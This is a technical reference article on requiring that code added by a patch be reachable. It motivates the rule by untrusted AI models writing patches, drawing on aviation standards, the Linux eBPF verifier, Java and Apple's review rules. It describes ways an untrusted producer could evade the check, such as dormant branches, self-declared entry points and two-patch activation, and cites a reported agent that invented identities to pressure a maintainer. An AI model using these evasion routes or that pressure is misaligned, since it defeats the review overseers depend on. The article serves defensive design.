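# Reachability requirements for newly added code without callers

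## What the requirement is and what it guards against

A reachability requirement allows a change to add a function, flag or permission to a program only if the changed program uses the new item, a test exercises it, or the project has declared it a place where execution starts. The requirement guards against unused code, which is hard to judge because nobody can observe what it does. A later change can also activate such code with a single line. Aircraft software standards and the Linux kernel's reviewers have similar, older rules. The requirement matters most when an AI model that the project does not trust writes the change.

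A patch is a submitted change that the project accepts or refuses as a unit. (On GitHub, patches arrive as "pull requests".) The producer is whoever wrote the patch. A certificate is evidence that the producer submits with the patch and that a simple checker can verify without trusting the producer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked out this arrangement for operating systems that have to run untrusted code. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the producer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the system validates the proof before running the code. Validation took 1 to 3 milliseconds for the network filters in their experiments and needed no cryptography or trusted third party. The producer has to find the proof, which can be very hard, while the system only has to check it, which is easy.

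A certificate of reachability is simpler than a safety proof. For a new function, it can be a list of calls that leads from an entry point of the program to that function, and the checker only has to confirm each call.

### Reachable, live and dormant

An entry point is anything that can be started from outside the program, such as a main function, a handler for web requests, or a published library function. The program's call graph has a node for every function and an edge from one function to another wherever the first may call the second. A function is reachable if a path through this graph leads to it from an entry point. The strict form of the requirement is that every function a patch adds must be reachable.

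Live code is code that some real run of the program has executed, which is a stronger condition than reachability. If the only call to a function sits behind a switch that nobody ever turns on, the function is reachable, because the edge exists, but it is not live. Dormant code is code in the program that nothing yet runs, so it includes this function as well as everything in S minus R.

The familiar phrase "dead code" blurs several of these. MITRE's *CWE-561*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as code that "can never be executed" and then warns that different groups mean different things by it. It helps to keep three cases apart:

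- Code is unreachable when no run can arrive at it. A statement directly after a `return` is unreachable, and so is a function that no chain of calls connects to an entry point.
- Code is unused when nothing else in the program refers to it. Most unused functions are also unreachable, but the two can come apart. MITRE gives the example of two methods that call only each other: each has a user, and neither can ever run.
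- Code whose result is ignored does run, and then nothing reads what it computed. Compiler writers call this dead code too.

The requirement covers the first two cases. A function whose result is ignored passes, and should pass even under a strict checker, because it is reachable and may well have other effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

Tools classify unused code in yet another way. MathWorks' *CWE Rule 561* documents a checker that reports three problems separately: a block whose condition never holds, a function that nothing calls, and statements stranded after a `return` or `break`. Only the second concerns whole functions. The others can also be serious. MITRE lists the Apple bug known as "goto fail", in which a misplaced jump kept the code for checking a server's identity from running. A rule about whole functions does not catch this kind of fault, because the function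 containing the stranded lines still runs.

### Two patches with nothing wrong in either

Suppose a patch adds a function to a payroll program, but nothing calls it. All the tests pass because none of them runs the function. The reviewer has little reason to study it closely, since any faults in it have no effect yet. Some weeks later, another patch adds a one-line call to the function. Its reviewer sees only that line in the change, not the body of the function, which the project has already accepted.

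A check of each patch alone correctly finds nothing wrong, because the first changes no behaviour and the second adds no new function. But the program only runs the two patches together, and nobody has examined them that way.

This can happen without bad intent. In the drawing program LaTeXDraw, the class for dots contains two methods, `rescaleX` and `rescaleY`, that the program never executes. Romano, Vendome and colleagues point out in *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code* that both methods are also wrong, because they move the dot instead of resizing it. A developer asked to change how dots scale could easily find them by name, add a call, and end up debugging code that had looked finished for years.

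The requirement closes the gap by making the function and its first use arrive in the same patch, so that the reviewer can read the body and the call together and the tests can run the result. An alternative is to accept the function and review it again when it gains its first caller. The requirement creates some friction for honest developers, who also write code before its caller exists, and some of that code does gain a caller later.

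Idle code can also do harm without a second patch. MITRE notes that an attacker who has exploited another weakness, such as a buffer overflow, may be able to redirect execution into code that the program would otherwise never run.

The two-patch problem gets worse as the number of patches grows. Among 20 patches, there are 190 pairs in which the earlier patch could have set up the later one, and among 400 there are 79,800. An AI model can easily produce 400 patches, and no reviewer will compare every pair. The requirement avoids these comparisons by making each patch account for the code it adds, so the work grows with the number of patches rather than the number of pairs.

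Ordinary review does not look like a dependable safeguard either. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 patches that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the patches, and 54.9% of the merged ones, or about 46% of all those submitted, went in without further modification. Much of this was routine work such as refactoring and documentation, so the figures don't indicate carelessness, but they do show how often the first version is also the final one. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents write more redundant code than human developers do, meaning code that repeats the function of other code in different words, and that reviewers nonetheless express less negative sentiment about the agents' patches. Redundant code may still be in use, but it is a similar kind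 of surplus, and the reviewers did not push back on it.

Maintainers reject some idle code on their own judgement. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted several hundred rejected agent patches by hand and has a category for those that hold only setup, configuration or scaffolding (code that a producer adds in good faith before the code that will use it). A producer's description of a patch is weak evidence either way. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agent patches had descriptions badly at odds with the code, including some that claimed changes that were not there. That share is small, but it is enough that a statement like "the next patch will use this" cannot serve as a certificate.

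An untrusted producer may describe its work badly or, worse, actively deceive reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which an agent invented online identities to press a maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. The case involved social pressure rather than dormant code, but it is a good reason to want a check that does not depend on the producer's good faith.

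### What idle code does to readers

Even if every producer were honest, there would still be an argument for the rule because unused code misleads the people who have to understand the program.

In *Are Unreachable Methods Harmful?*, Romano, Vendome and colleagues tested this with 47 undergraduates at the University of Basilicata. The students worked on LaTazza, a 1,291-line Java program that manages drink sales for a coffee maker. Of its 116 methods, 44 were unreachable. The researchers randomly assigned 27 students to the original program and 20 to a copy without the unreachable methods. All the students answered five open questions about how the program works and then made five changes to it.

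The score for the questions ranged from 0 to 1 and was calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of a student's answers that were right and recall R is the share of the right answers that the student gave. Students with the clean copy averaged 0.87, and those with the original averaged 0.76. Both groups took about 35 minutes. On the five changes, the researchers found no significant difference in correctness or speed, possibly because the students knew the code by then.

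Romano and colleagues repeated the comprehension task with 19 graduate students at Basilicata and 11 students at the College of William & Mary, this time on aTunes, a media player of 42,357 lines. The table gives average scores from the longer study, which averaged separate scores for each question, so the LaTazza figures differ slightly from those above.

| Program and participants | Without unused code | With unused code |
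|---|---|---|
| LaTazza, 47 undergraduates | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| aTunes, 19 graduate students | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| aTunes, 11 students | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| All 77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The students with unused code in front of them scored lower overall, and the difference was statistically significant. Again, there was no significant difference in time.

Length alone is a poor explanation for why the clean copies were easier. aTunes lost about 4% of its lines and LaTazza about 16%, but the gap in scores was wider for aTunes. The choice of questions is a better reason for caution. The researchers built the tasks around unused code in the programs, so the result measures how badly such code misleads people who run into it, which is likely more than its average effect across a whole program. The participants were also students, few of whom had any professional experience.

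The evidence on changes to unfamiliar code is limited. Six people each worked on four changes to LaTeXDraw. The three with a clean copy completed 42% of the changes correctly on average, compared with 33% for the three with the original. The researchers ran no statistical test because there were so few participants.

On 14 occasions in the LaTazza experiment, a student carrying out a change request edited a method that could never run, and in 10 of those cases the student did not produce a correct solution. Romano and colleagues remark that such an edit has no effect "unless someone makes this method reachable". The students had accidentally made the kind of dormant change that the two-patch problem involves.

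A reachability check will reject a lot of code. Romano and colleagues ran an automatic detector on 35 Java desktop applications and found unused methods in 32 of them. On average, these made up 16% of an application's methods. Some may have been intended for future use, which the detector could not determine.

### An example patch

Take a patch to a small invoicing service in Python. It adds six functions, a flag and a permission:

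| New item | What it does | What connects it to the service |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_line` | Reads one line of an uploaded invoice | An existing request handler calls it |
| `tax_table` | Builds a table of taxes | Only `tax_row` calls it |
| `tax_row` | Builds one row of that table | Only `tax_table` calls it |
| `refund_hook` | Processes a refund | A configuration file contains its name, and the service loads it by that name |
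| `export_csv` | Writes invoices to a spreadsheet file | Only a test calls it |
| `fast_sync` | A flag for a quicker way of synchronising accounts | Its default is off |
| Permission to delete files | Lets the service delete files | Nothing in the service uses it |
| `ledger_v2` | Records payments in a new format | Nothing calls it yet; the next patch is meant to |

The crudest version of the requirement is that every new function must have a caller somewhere in the code. On this patch, that rule accepts `tax_table` and `tax_row` because they call each other, although no request to the service can reach them. It also wrongly rejects `refund_hook`, which the service does load. It doesn't cover the flag or the permission, because neither is a function.

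## Rules already in force that refuse unused code

A project that wants a reachability check can borrow from rules that engineers already follow for software ranging from flight systems to phone apps. Nobody wrote these rules with AI models in mind, but each requires whoever submits the code to account for parts that don't run. Most also allow some of that code to stay, and those exceptions need the closest reading because an untrusted producer would look for loopholes there first.

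### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities accept as a way to get the software in an aircraft approved. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, with level A the most critical. Every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement, which is a written statement of something the software must do. The developer shows this in four steps:

1. The team writes the requirements and then the code that meets them.
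2. It derives tests from the requirements rather than from the code.
3. It runs the tests and measures which parts of the code they execute. At level C, every statement has to run. At level B, each decision, such as an `if`, must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show in addition that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.
4. It explains every part of the code that the tests did not execute.

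The measurement is useful only because of step 2. A tester who worked from the code could write a test for each unused function, and coverage would reach 100% without revealing any surplus code. Pothon (2012) notes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that DO-178C now states clearly that only tests based on requirements count. In the invoicing patch, only a test calls `export_csv`. Under DO-178C, that test would count only if a requirement called for spreadsheet exports.

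The explanations in step 4 come down to four:

| Explanation | What it means | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers the code, but no test exercises it | Adds the test |
| Missing requirement | The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down | Writes the requirement and tests against it |
| Extraneous or dead code | No requirement covers the code, and the software doesn't need it | Removes the code and works out what to verify again |
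| Deactivated code | The code is there on purpose but is off in this configuration | Keeps the code and shows that nothing can switch it on by accident |

DO-178C makes it harder for a developer to justify an unexplained function by writing a requirement to fit it. A requirement that goes beyond the higher-level requirements is called "derived". Pothon explains that the team has to give a reason for each derived requirement and pass it on to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The developer therefore has to convince someone outside the programming team that the requirement is justified.

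Deactivated code may stay because someone decided in advance to keep it. For example, a manufacturer might install the same program in aircraft with and without some optional equipment, and use a wired pin to indicate which kind of aircraft the program is in. Removing the optional part would mean getting two programs approved instead of one. According to Pothon, the code still has to trace to a requirement, the plans have to identify it, and the design has to include a mechanism that prevents accidental activation. The team also has to develop it in the same way as the rest of the code, unless it is not meant to run in any configuration. In that case, the team may develop it to a lower level or verify it less thoroughly, which makes the mechanism that keeps it off especially important.

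The previous edition, DO-178B, dealt with deactivated code mainly when a team was integrating the software or explaining gaps in coverage, after the code had been found. DO-178C moves the decision to the planning stage, so a team that finds an unexplained function late in the project can't easily call it deactivated if the plans don't mention it. A check on patches could likewise accept a declaration that comes with the patch but not one that the producer adds after the patch is refused.

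At level A, the standard also requires the team to analyse the output of the compiler and other build tools, and to verify any code sequence that doesn't trace directly to the source code. A developer who relies on a good service record must also take into account any code that stayed off during the period it covers.

The developer does all this analysis, and the aviation authority reviews the plans and the results.

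NASA's *SWE-189*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, lists the same four explanations and requires the project manager to act on each one. Assurance staff analyse the untested code and its risks, and the project team presents its reasons for leaving the code untested at major milestones. For the two highest classes of software, the handbook recommends that tests cover 100% of statements and decisions. For the next two classes, the project team agrees a coverage figure with a technical authority.

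NASA is more lenient about extraneous and dead code. Its handbook says that leaving such code untested may be acceptable, and adds only that the manager "may want to ensure" that it doesn't run by accident. Deactivated code traces to a requirement in DO-178C, but the handbook describes it as code that traces to no requirement "for the current system" and is meant to run in certain configurations. Both may well be describing the same code, with a requirement that belongs to another configuration. But the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to keep a function without a good reason, because under NASA's wording they would need only a configuration in which the code is supposed to run, not the requirement itself.

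### The Linux eBPF verifier

eBPF lets a user load a small program into the running Linux kernel, for example to filter network packets. A fault inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks each program before it may run. Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code addressed the same problem, but the producer of an eBPF program attaches no proof. The kernel does the whole analysis itself.

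The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two passes. The first checks where execution could go and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. The second simulates the possible paths from the first instruction and tracks what each register (a small storage slot used by instructions) could contain. The checker for classic BPF, the older form of the system, allows unreachable instructions.

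The Linux kernel's */linux/kernel/bpf/cfg.c* (2026) contains the current control-flow pass. It works like this:

1. It puts the program's first instruction on a stack, which is a list of instructions still to deal with.
2. It takes the instruction at the top of the stack and finds every place where execution could go next, such as the following instruction, the target of a jump or the start of a function. It adds any place that it has not seen before to the stack.
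3. When an instruction leads nowhere new, the pass marks it as explored and takes it off the stack.
4. When the stack is empty, the pass repeats the search from the program's exception callback, if it has one. This is a function that handles errors.
5. It goes through all the instructions in order. If any of them lacks the mark, it refuses the whole program with the message "unreachable insn" and the instruction's number.

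An eBPF program therefore has at most two entry points in this search, and the producer can't add more by declaring them. The pass also follows indirect calls and jumps. If a program takes the address of one of its own functions to use it as a callback, the pass counts that as a way to reach the function. If a jump picks its target from a table at run time, the pass follows every entry in the table, and it rejects the program if it can't find a table. Missing edges are therefore a much smaller problem here than in ordinary software, where a program may compute the name of a function as it runs.

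The control-flow pass ignores values, however. Consider this program:

```
0: r1 = 1
1: if r1 == 1 goto 4
2: r0 = 5
3: exit
4: r0 = 0
5: exit
```

The `if` on line 1 could in principle go either way, so the pass follows both branches, marks all six instructions and accepts the program. If line 1 were a plain `goto 4`, no path would lead to line 2 and the pass would refuse the program. The two versions behave identically, though, because `r1` is always 1.

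The simulation pass does detect this, because it tracks the value of `r1`, which is 1, and so never visits lines 2 and 3. But the kernel also translates the skipped instructions into machine code, and in 2017 this turned out to be a weakness. Starovoitov (2017), one of eBPF's maintainers, pointed out that a malicious program could put malformed instructions in a branch behind a comparison that always comes out the same way. The branch would never run, but its instructions could still disrupt the translator. His fix made the verifier mark each instruction it simulates and then overwrite the rest with no-operations, which do nothing.

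LLVM, the compiler that produces many eBPF programs, generates this kind of dead code from valid C because it analyses the flow of data less thoroughly than the verifier does. Starovoitov concluded that the kernel could not reject such programs, although rejecting them would have been simpler. A rejection would have been a false alarm, since the code was unused for a legitimate reason, and the C programmer could have done little about it.

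Borkmann's *bpf: improve dead code sanitizing* soon replaced the no-operations with an instruction that jumps to itself. Its offset is −1 because eBPF counts jumps from the next instruction. Borkmann cited a recent bug that had led the verifier to treat a branch as dead, and skip checking it, when the branch could run. If that happened again, execution would run through the no-operations and, if they were at the end of the program, continue into whatever came next in memory. With the new instruction, execution would get stuck at the first one it reached. Borkmann would have preferred the program to exit with an error code, but that takes two instructions, and the gap to fill can be just one instruction long. Also, one eBPF function can call another, and the caller wouldn't have known that the value it got back meant an error.

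A program stuck in a loop is not a good result, but it is better than one running through unchecked memory. Other tools that disable code they consider dead could take the same precaution. They will sometimes be wrong, and the replacement code should then fail obviously.

The change also caused problems for harmless programs. *bpf, x64: fix JIT emission for dead code* (Borello, 2018) describes a program with a flag set to `false` and some code that runs only `if (flag)`. LLVM did not remove that code, leaving runs of about 500 and 1,000 dead instructions. Replacing each dead instruction with a jump to itself made the program much harder to translate into machine code, although similar programs had worked in every earlier kernel release. Borello fixed this by having the translator treat the self-jump as a special case with a known size.

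Kicinski later made the kernel delete the dead instructions when root, the most privileged user, loads the program. Under *bpf: verifier: remove dead code*, the kernel still overwrote them in programs loaded by other users. The deletion code remains in the Linux kernel's */linux/kernel/bpf/fixups.c*, which dates from April 2026. That code removes each run of instructions that the simulation pass never marked, and it makes a conditional jump unconditional when only one side is live.

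That same month, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/const_fold.c* (2026), the developers added a step before the simulation pass. It identifies which registers hold constants. If a conditional jump compares two constants, the step determines the outcome and rewrites the jump, which makes the translated program smaller. They also added a check that the constants match what the simulation pass finds.

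The kernel test file *verifier bpf trap* contains programs that call `__bpf_trap`, a function that should never run. The verifier is supposed to reject a program if execution can reach the call, and accept it if the call is in dead code.

The control-flow pass is by far the easier of the two passes to copy. It takes up about 600 lines, including helper functions and comments, while the main verifier file still has about 20,000 lines after the developers moved 8,000 elsewhere in April 2026. People can realistically audit 600 lines, which matters if the check has to hold up against an untrusted producer.

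### Exported symbols in the Linux kernel

The kernel can also load modules, such as device drivers, while it is running. A module can call a kernel function only if a developer has exported it by adding an `EXPORT_SYMBOL` line to the source. Kernel developers generally refuse a new export unless a module in the kernel's own source tree uses it. When the last such module is removed, someone usually sends a patch to remove the export too. People enforce this rather than any single tool, with reviewers asking what uses each new export and developers searching the tree for unused ones.

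If other kernel code calls a function that fails the test, the function stays and loses only its export. That can still cause problems for people whose modules are outside the kernel tree. The ZFS file system, for example, used an exported function to access the processor's vector registers, which speed up its calculations. Linux 5.0, released in 2019, stopped exporting that function because no module in the tree needed it, so the ZFS developers had to find another way.

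To the ZFS developers, this was a false alarm about code that was in use. The kernel developers knew that the code might have outside users but decided not to count them, because they don't promise to keep internal functions stable. Between 2006 and 2021, a developer could mark an export as unused instead of deleting it. The kernel then logged a warning when a module relied on that export, which gave outside module authors time to object or adapt.

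A related argument in 2007 concerned a different proposal. Andi Kleen, a kernel developer, wanted to divide exported symbols into groups so that only particular modules could use the internal ones. He argued that the kernel had become too big to enforce such limits by review alone. Russell (2007), replying on the kernel mailing list, asked for an example of a module in the tree that used a symbol it shouldn't. He also doubted that a mechanism would help where review had failed: "If people aren't reviewing, this won't make them review."

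That is a fair warning about reachability checks too, because a reviewer who sees that the check passed may read the new function less carefully. But Kleen's point about scale is stronger now that an AI model can submit hundreds of patches.

Russell also wrote that once a symbol has more than one user in the tree, it is hard to argue against a module outside the tree using it as well. A producer who wanted a powerful function exported could supply a small, plausible module that calls it. The export would then meet the rule, and any other module could call the function too.

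### Java's unreachable statements

Under the Java Language Specification, a program that contains an unreachable statement does not compile. A statement directly after a `return` breaks this rule, as does the body of a `while (false)` loop. The compiler enforces the rule, so no human review is needed. The specification also defines exactly how compilers must determine whether a statement is reachable, so switching compilers doesn't change the result.

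It makes an exception for `if`. These two fragments do the same thing, which is nothing, but only the second one compiles:

```
while (false) { x = 3; }
if (false) { x = 3; }
```

Java's designers deliberately made the compiler treat `if` differently from `while`. Developers often define a constant such as `DEBUG`, set it to `false`, and put diagnostic code inside `if (DEBUG)`. The designers wanted them to be able to change the constant to `true` and recompile without changing any other code. If the compiler treated `if` like `while`, programs with debugging switched off this way would fail to compile.

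The exception is reasonable, but it matches the two-patch problem almost exactly. One patch adds a block of code under `if (DEBUG)`, and a later patch changes one word to enable it. The compiler checks the disabled block for syntax and type errors, but the code could still do something harmful when it runs.

The rule also covers only statements inside a method. A method that nothing calls still compiles, and so would a Java version of `tax_table` and `tax_row`, which call only each other.

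### Apple's rule on dormant features

Apple reviews apps before it offers them in its App Store. Its App Review Guidelines forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Developers must describe new features specifically in their notes to the reviewers and make them accessible for testing. Apple can reject an app that breaks the rule, and it can expel developers from its programme for repeated or especially serious violations.

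The guideline covers what an app can do rather than how its code is structured. Apple's reviewers normally receive a compiled app without its source, so they can't compute which functions are reachable. They can run the app, examine the compiled file with automated tools and read what the developer has told them. The guideline therefore makes an exception for features the developer discloses. For instance, a feature behind a login may pass if the developer supplies a demonstration account, because the reviewer can then see it working.

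Epic Games showed how this can fail. In August 2020 it submitted a version of Fortnite with a feature that let players pay it directly, which Apple's rules did not allow. Epic didn't tell the reviewers about the feature, and it was off when they looked. Apple approved the update. About ten days later Epic switched the feature on from its own servers, and Apple removed the game from the store the same day.

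This was the two-patch problem, except that activating the code didn't require a second patch. The switch was on a server outside the app, so there was no later change to the app to review. A reachability check on the app's code would probably have found nothing wrong either, because the code had a caller and would run once the server returned a different response.

### What the rules have in common

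The table compares what three of the rules would do with items from the invoicing patch if they applied to it.

| New item | DO-178C | eBPF verifier | Java compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tax_table` and `tax_row`, which call only each other | Refuses them if no requirement covers them | Refuses the whole program | Accepts them |
| `ledger_v2`, which is waiting for the next patch | Refuses it, unless the plans declared it as deactivated code | Refuses the whole program | Accepts it |
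| `export_csv`, which only a test calls | Accepts it if a requirement calls for it | Refuses the whole program, unless the test is part of it | Accepts it |
| Code behind the `fast_sync` flag, which is off | Accepts it as deactivated code, if a guard keeps it off | Accepts the program, but disables the code if the flag can never be on | Accepts it |

Under all of these rules, whoever submits unused code has to justify it. An aviation authority or a kernel reviewer can object to an unused function without showing that it is dangerous.

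Nearly all of these rules allow code behind a switch, because honest developers often use switches, but they treat that code very differently. Java leaves it intact, so one edit can make it run. DO-178C also leaves it intact but requires a guard and a plan. The eBPF verifier overwrites or deletes it, so a producer gains nothing by including it.

A project can't simply copy the verifier's approach for its own source code. Developers who add a flag expect the code behind it to work when they turn it on, and they would object to a tool that deleted it. The verifier also examines the whole program every time someone loads it, so if a new version turns the flag on, the verifier checks the newly live code before it runs. Patch review lacks this safeguard because reviewers usually see only the lines that changed.

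The rules also differ in how much they rely on the developer's own account of the code. A DO-178C team has to explain a derived requirement to safety assessors outside the team. Kernel reviewers want to see a module that uses the export, which anyone can inspect. Apple relies much more on the developer's description, and Epic left the feature out of its description. A reachability rule that let producers declare their own entry points would have the same weakness as Apple's rule.

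## Writing the rule: callers, entry points and who may declare them

To avoid the weakness of Apple's rule, a reachability rule must specify who may declare an entry point and when a new item counts as in use.

The formal statement below is this reference's own and does not come from a standard. Let:

- A be the set of items that the patch adds
- G be the call graph of the program after the patch
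- R be the set of entry points
- T be the set of items that an accepted test covers
- X be the set of items with an exemption, which is a recorded permission for an unused item to stay, with an owner and an end date

The patch passes if every item in A is in Reach(R, G), T or X. Reach(R, G) is the smallest set that contains every entry point and contains g whenever it contains f and G has an edge from f to g. Flags and permissions are not nodes in a call graph, so a project must define separately what counts as using one.

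For the six functions in the invoicing patch, the condition gives these results:

| New function | Does it have a caller? | Is it in Reach(R, G)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_line` | Yes, a request handler | Yes | Passes |
| `tax_table` | Yes, `tax_row` | No | Fails |
| `tax_row` | Yes, `tax_table` | No | Fails |
| `refund_hook` | None visible in the source code | Only if someone declares it | Depends on the declaration |
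| `export_csv` | Yes, a test | No | Passes if the project accepts the test |
| `ledger_v2` | No | No | Passes only with an exemption |

The two tax functions are enough to sink the whole patch.

A should also include existing functions that the patch changes. Otherwise a producer could replace the body of an old function that nothing calls, without adding any item. However, someone who renames a variable across the whole code base would then have to account for every unused function the change touches. A project may want to leave out edits that it can reproduce with an automatic renaming or formatting tool.

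A patch can also create dormant code by removing the only call to an old function. The function stays in the program, and a later patch can call it again. To catch this, the checker can compute which functions are reachable before and after the patch and report any that are no longer reachable but are still in the code.

### Why having a caller is not enough

`tax_table` and `tax_row` satisfy a rule that requires only a caller, and so does any function that calls itself. The rule is still attractive because a text search can nearly enforce it.

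Programming language designers have dealt with the same problem in memory management, which has two basic ways to find objects a program no longer needs. Reference counting frees an object when the number of references to it reaches zero. Tracing starts from the roots, such as the variables currently in use, follows every reference and frees whatever it didn't reach. Checking whether a function has a caller is like reference counting, and checking whether it is reachable is like tracing.

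The *Garbage collector design* document for CPython, the standard implementation of Python, gives the example of a list that contains itself. When the program drops its last reference to the list, the list's reference count stays at one because the list still refers to itself. CPython therefore needs a second collector to find such cycles.

Bacon, Cheng and Rajan (2004), in *A Unified Theory of Garbage Collection*, explain the difference with a single equation. Write ρ(x) for the count of object x:

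ρ(x) = (number of times x is a root) + (number of references to x from objects w with ρ(w) > 0)

Suppose two objects refer only to each other and neither is a root. Setting both counts to 0 satisfies the equation, but so does setting both to 1, since each object then supports the other. Tracing starts with counts of zero and arrives at the smallest solution, while reference counting starts with counts that are too high and works down to the largest. The two solutions differ on exactly the cyclic garbage. The definition of Reach(R, G) therefore needs the word "smallest", because a set that included `tax_table` and `tax_row` would otherwise also qualify.

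A caller rule can be even weaker than reference counting, because it may not check whether the caller is itself in use. A producer could call the new function from an old function that nothing runs. Romano and colleagues' survey of Java applications suggests that such unused functions are easy to find.

Early versions of SCARF, Meta's system for deleting dead code, searched for references to each symbol (a named piece of code, such as a function or variable). According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), switching to analysing the whole graph led to a nearly 50% increase in the dead code removed from one of the company's largest codebases. Some of that increase may not have come from cycles, because the new version could also delete a whole chain of unused functions at once. However, engineers could run the older method on a small part of the code without first building the full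 graph.

Patches could be checked with less computation by using the method of CPython's cycle collector. The collector takes a set of candidate objects and subtracts the references that come from inside the set. Any object with a count still above zero must have a reference from outside, so the collector keeps it and everything reachable from it. If the candidates are the new functions, `tax_table` and `tax_row` both drop from 1 to 0, while `parse_line` stays at 1. But CPython's developers warn that this method misses any cycle that lies even partly outside the candidate set. In a patch, a new function whose callers lead back to old, unused code would look connected, so the method is safe only if the program had no unused code before the patch.

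### Functions, classes, files or branches

The project also has to choose how large an item is. A larger unit makes the check cheaper and lets more through:

| Unit | What the project checks | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| File or build target | Whether any program includes it | An unused function in a file that the program needs |
| Class | Whether any code uses the class | An unused method in that class |
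| Function | Whether a chain of calls leads to it | A branch that never runs, inside a function that does |
| Branch | Whether execution can take it | Code that goes wrong only for certain values |

Norman (2023) describes a Google system, Sensenmann, that works with build targets, which are the libraries, programs and tests that the build system knows about. The build system already records which target depends on which, so Sensenmann gets its graph with little extra work. It had deleted nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google. Build targets work for clean-up but would be a poor unit for judging patches, because a producer could add any number of unused functions to a library that some program already needs. SCARF works at the level of symbols and can detect a single unused variable inside a function.

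Functions are probably the best default unit for the rule, because they are the nodes of the call graph and a reviewer can read one as a whole. But checking only whether functions are reachable leaves a serious gap. A producer can put dormant code in a new branch of `parse_line`, behind a condition that no request currently meets. The patch would pass because it adds no function and the one it changes is reachable.

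Classes can create the same gap less visibly. Meta gives an example in which live code checks whether an object is a `PhotoRenderer` and, if so, calls its `render_photo` method. If nothing in the program creates a `PhotoRenderer`, the call can't happen, even though it appears in the source. SCARF uses this fact to delete the branch. A patch could add both the class and the check, leaving the method unreachable until a later patch creates the first object. Under a rule for object-oriented code, calls to a class's methods should therefore count only if the program creates an object of that class.

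### How projects declare entry points

Some entry points have to be declared because something outside the program starts them, or because the program finds them by name while it runs, as is often the case with plugins. Each software ecosystem has its own format for these declarations.

**Python packages.** An installed Python package lists its entry points in a file called `entry_points.txt`. According to PyPA's *Entry points specification*, each one has a group, a name and a reference to an object. If the invoicing service's package were called `invoices`, it could declare two of the new functions like this:

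```
[console_scripts]
export-invoices = invoices.files:export_csv

[invoices.hooks]
refund = invoices.refunds:refund_hook
```

The installer turns the first entry into a command, `export-invoices`, that imports `export_csv` and calls it with no arguments. The second entry has an effect only if some program looks up the group `invoices.hooks` and loads its entries. A checker can confirm that the function exists and that some code reads the group. It should parse the source rather than import it, because importing a Python module runs its top-level code, which the producer may have written.

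**Android manifests.** An Android app's manifest is an XML file with an element for each component, such as a screen or a background service, that gives the full name of the component's class. Android Developers' *App manifest overview* warns that the system can't start a component that is missing from the manifest. Android Developers' *Add keep rules* explains that R8, the tool that shrinks Android apps, starts its call graph at the manifest's entries and removes code that it can't reach from there.

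A Java program can ask for every available implementation of an interface without naming any of them. Each implementation's author puts a service file in the `META-INF/services` directory. OSGi's *Service Loader Mediator Specification* defines the format. The file's name is the full name of the interface, and it lists the full names of the classes that implement it. Java's service loader reads the file at run time and creates an object of each class the program asks for.

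GraalVM can compile a Java program into a standalone executable that contains only the parts its analysis finds necessary. That analysis can't follow reflection, in which the program computes the name of a class or method as it runs, so developers list the classes, methods and fields used this way in `reachability-metadata.json`, and the builder includes them. If an entry is missing, the program throws an error when it tries to use the class. GraalVM's *Reachability Metadata* also describes an optional "reason" field, which explains an entry but doesn't affect the build.

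R8 and the older tool ProGuard accept keep rules, which stop them from removing code. Guardsquare's *ProGuard manual* defines the `-keep` option as naming classes and members "to be preserved as entry points to your code". A rule can name one method or use a wildcard. For example, `-keep class com.mylibrary.** { *; }` covers all the classes, methods and fields in a package.

A library's public functions may not need a separate file to declare them as entry points, because the language's `public` keyword or a naming convention already marks them. A tool that shrinks the library must treat them all as entry points, or it would remove functions that the library's users need.

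Across these formats, leaving out a necessary declaration usually causes a visible failure, such as a component that won't start or an error about a missing class, while adding an unnecessary one does little more than waste some space. Honest developers therefore have a reason to declare too much, and Android Developers' *About keep rules* advises against keeping classes "just in case". Existing declaration files are likely to contain surplus entries before any untrusted producer edits them.

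### What a declaration proves

If a patch can add to R, its producer can satisfy the condition without connecting the new code to anything. For example, the producer could get `ledger_v2` accepted by adding one line to the Python file above to make the function a command. The function would then be an entry point, so the certificate would be a chain with no calls for the checker to confirm. The checker could establish that the function exists and that the installer would create the command, but not that anyone will run it.

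One declaration can also cover many functions. The producer could write a function `register` that calls `ledger_v2`, `tax_table` and anything else that lacks a caller, and declare only `register`, which would count as one new declaration.

A false declaration may leave the program less safe than the dormant function alone, because someone outside the program can then start the function directly, without a second patch. A project that refuses unused functions but accepts any declaration encourages producers to add entry points.

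Some declarations do support a stronger check. `refund_hook` isn't really a place where execution starts from outside, because the service itself loads it. GraalVM has a way to express this. An entry can carry a `typeReached` condition naming another class, and the builder includes the entry only if that class is reachable. At run time, the entry stays unavailable until the program reaches the class. A project could record the same relationship for its Python hook:

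```
from: invoices.hooks:load_hooks
to:   invoices.refunds:refund_hook
```

This adds an edge to G instead of an entry point to R. If nothing reaches `load_hooks`, `refund_hook` fails as well. A reviewer can also check the claim against `load_hooks` and the configuration file. Projects should prefer this form wherever the program itself makes the hidden call, and reserve R for functions that something outside the program starts.

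### Who may add an entry point

The most direct remedy is to require approval from someone other than the producer. Under DO-178C, derived requirements similarly go to safety assessors. The approver's job is narrower than a code reviewer's, since it is mainly to find out what will start the function. Approval still takes time, however, and can become routine. Another copy of the AI model that wrote the patch should not count as a separate party.

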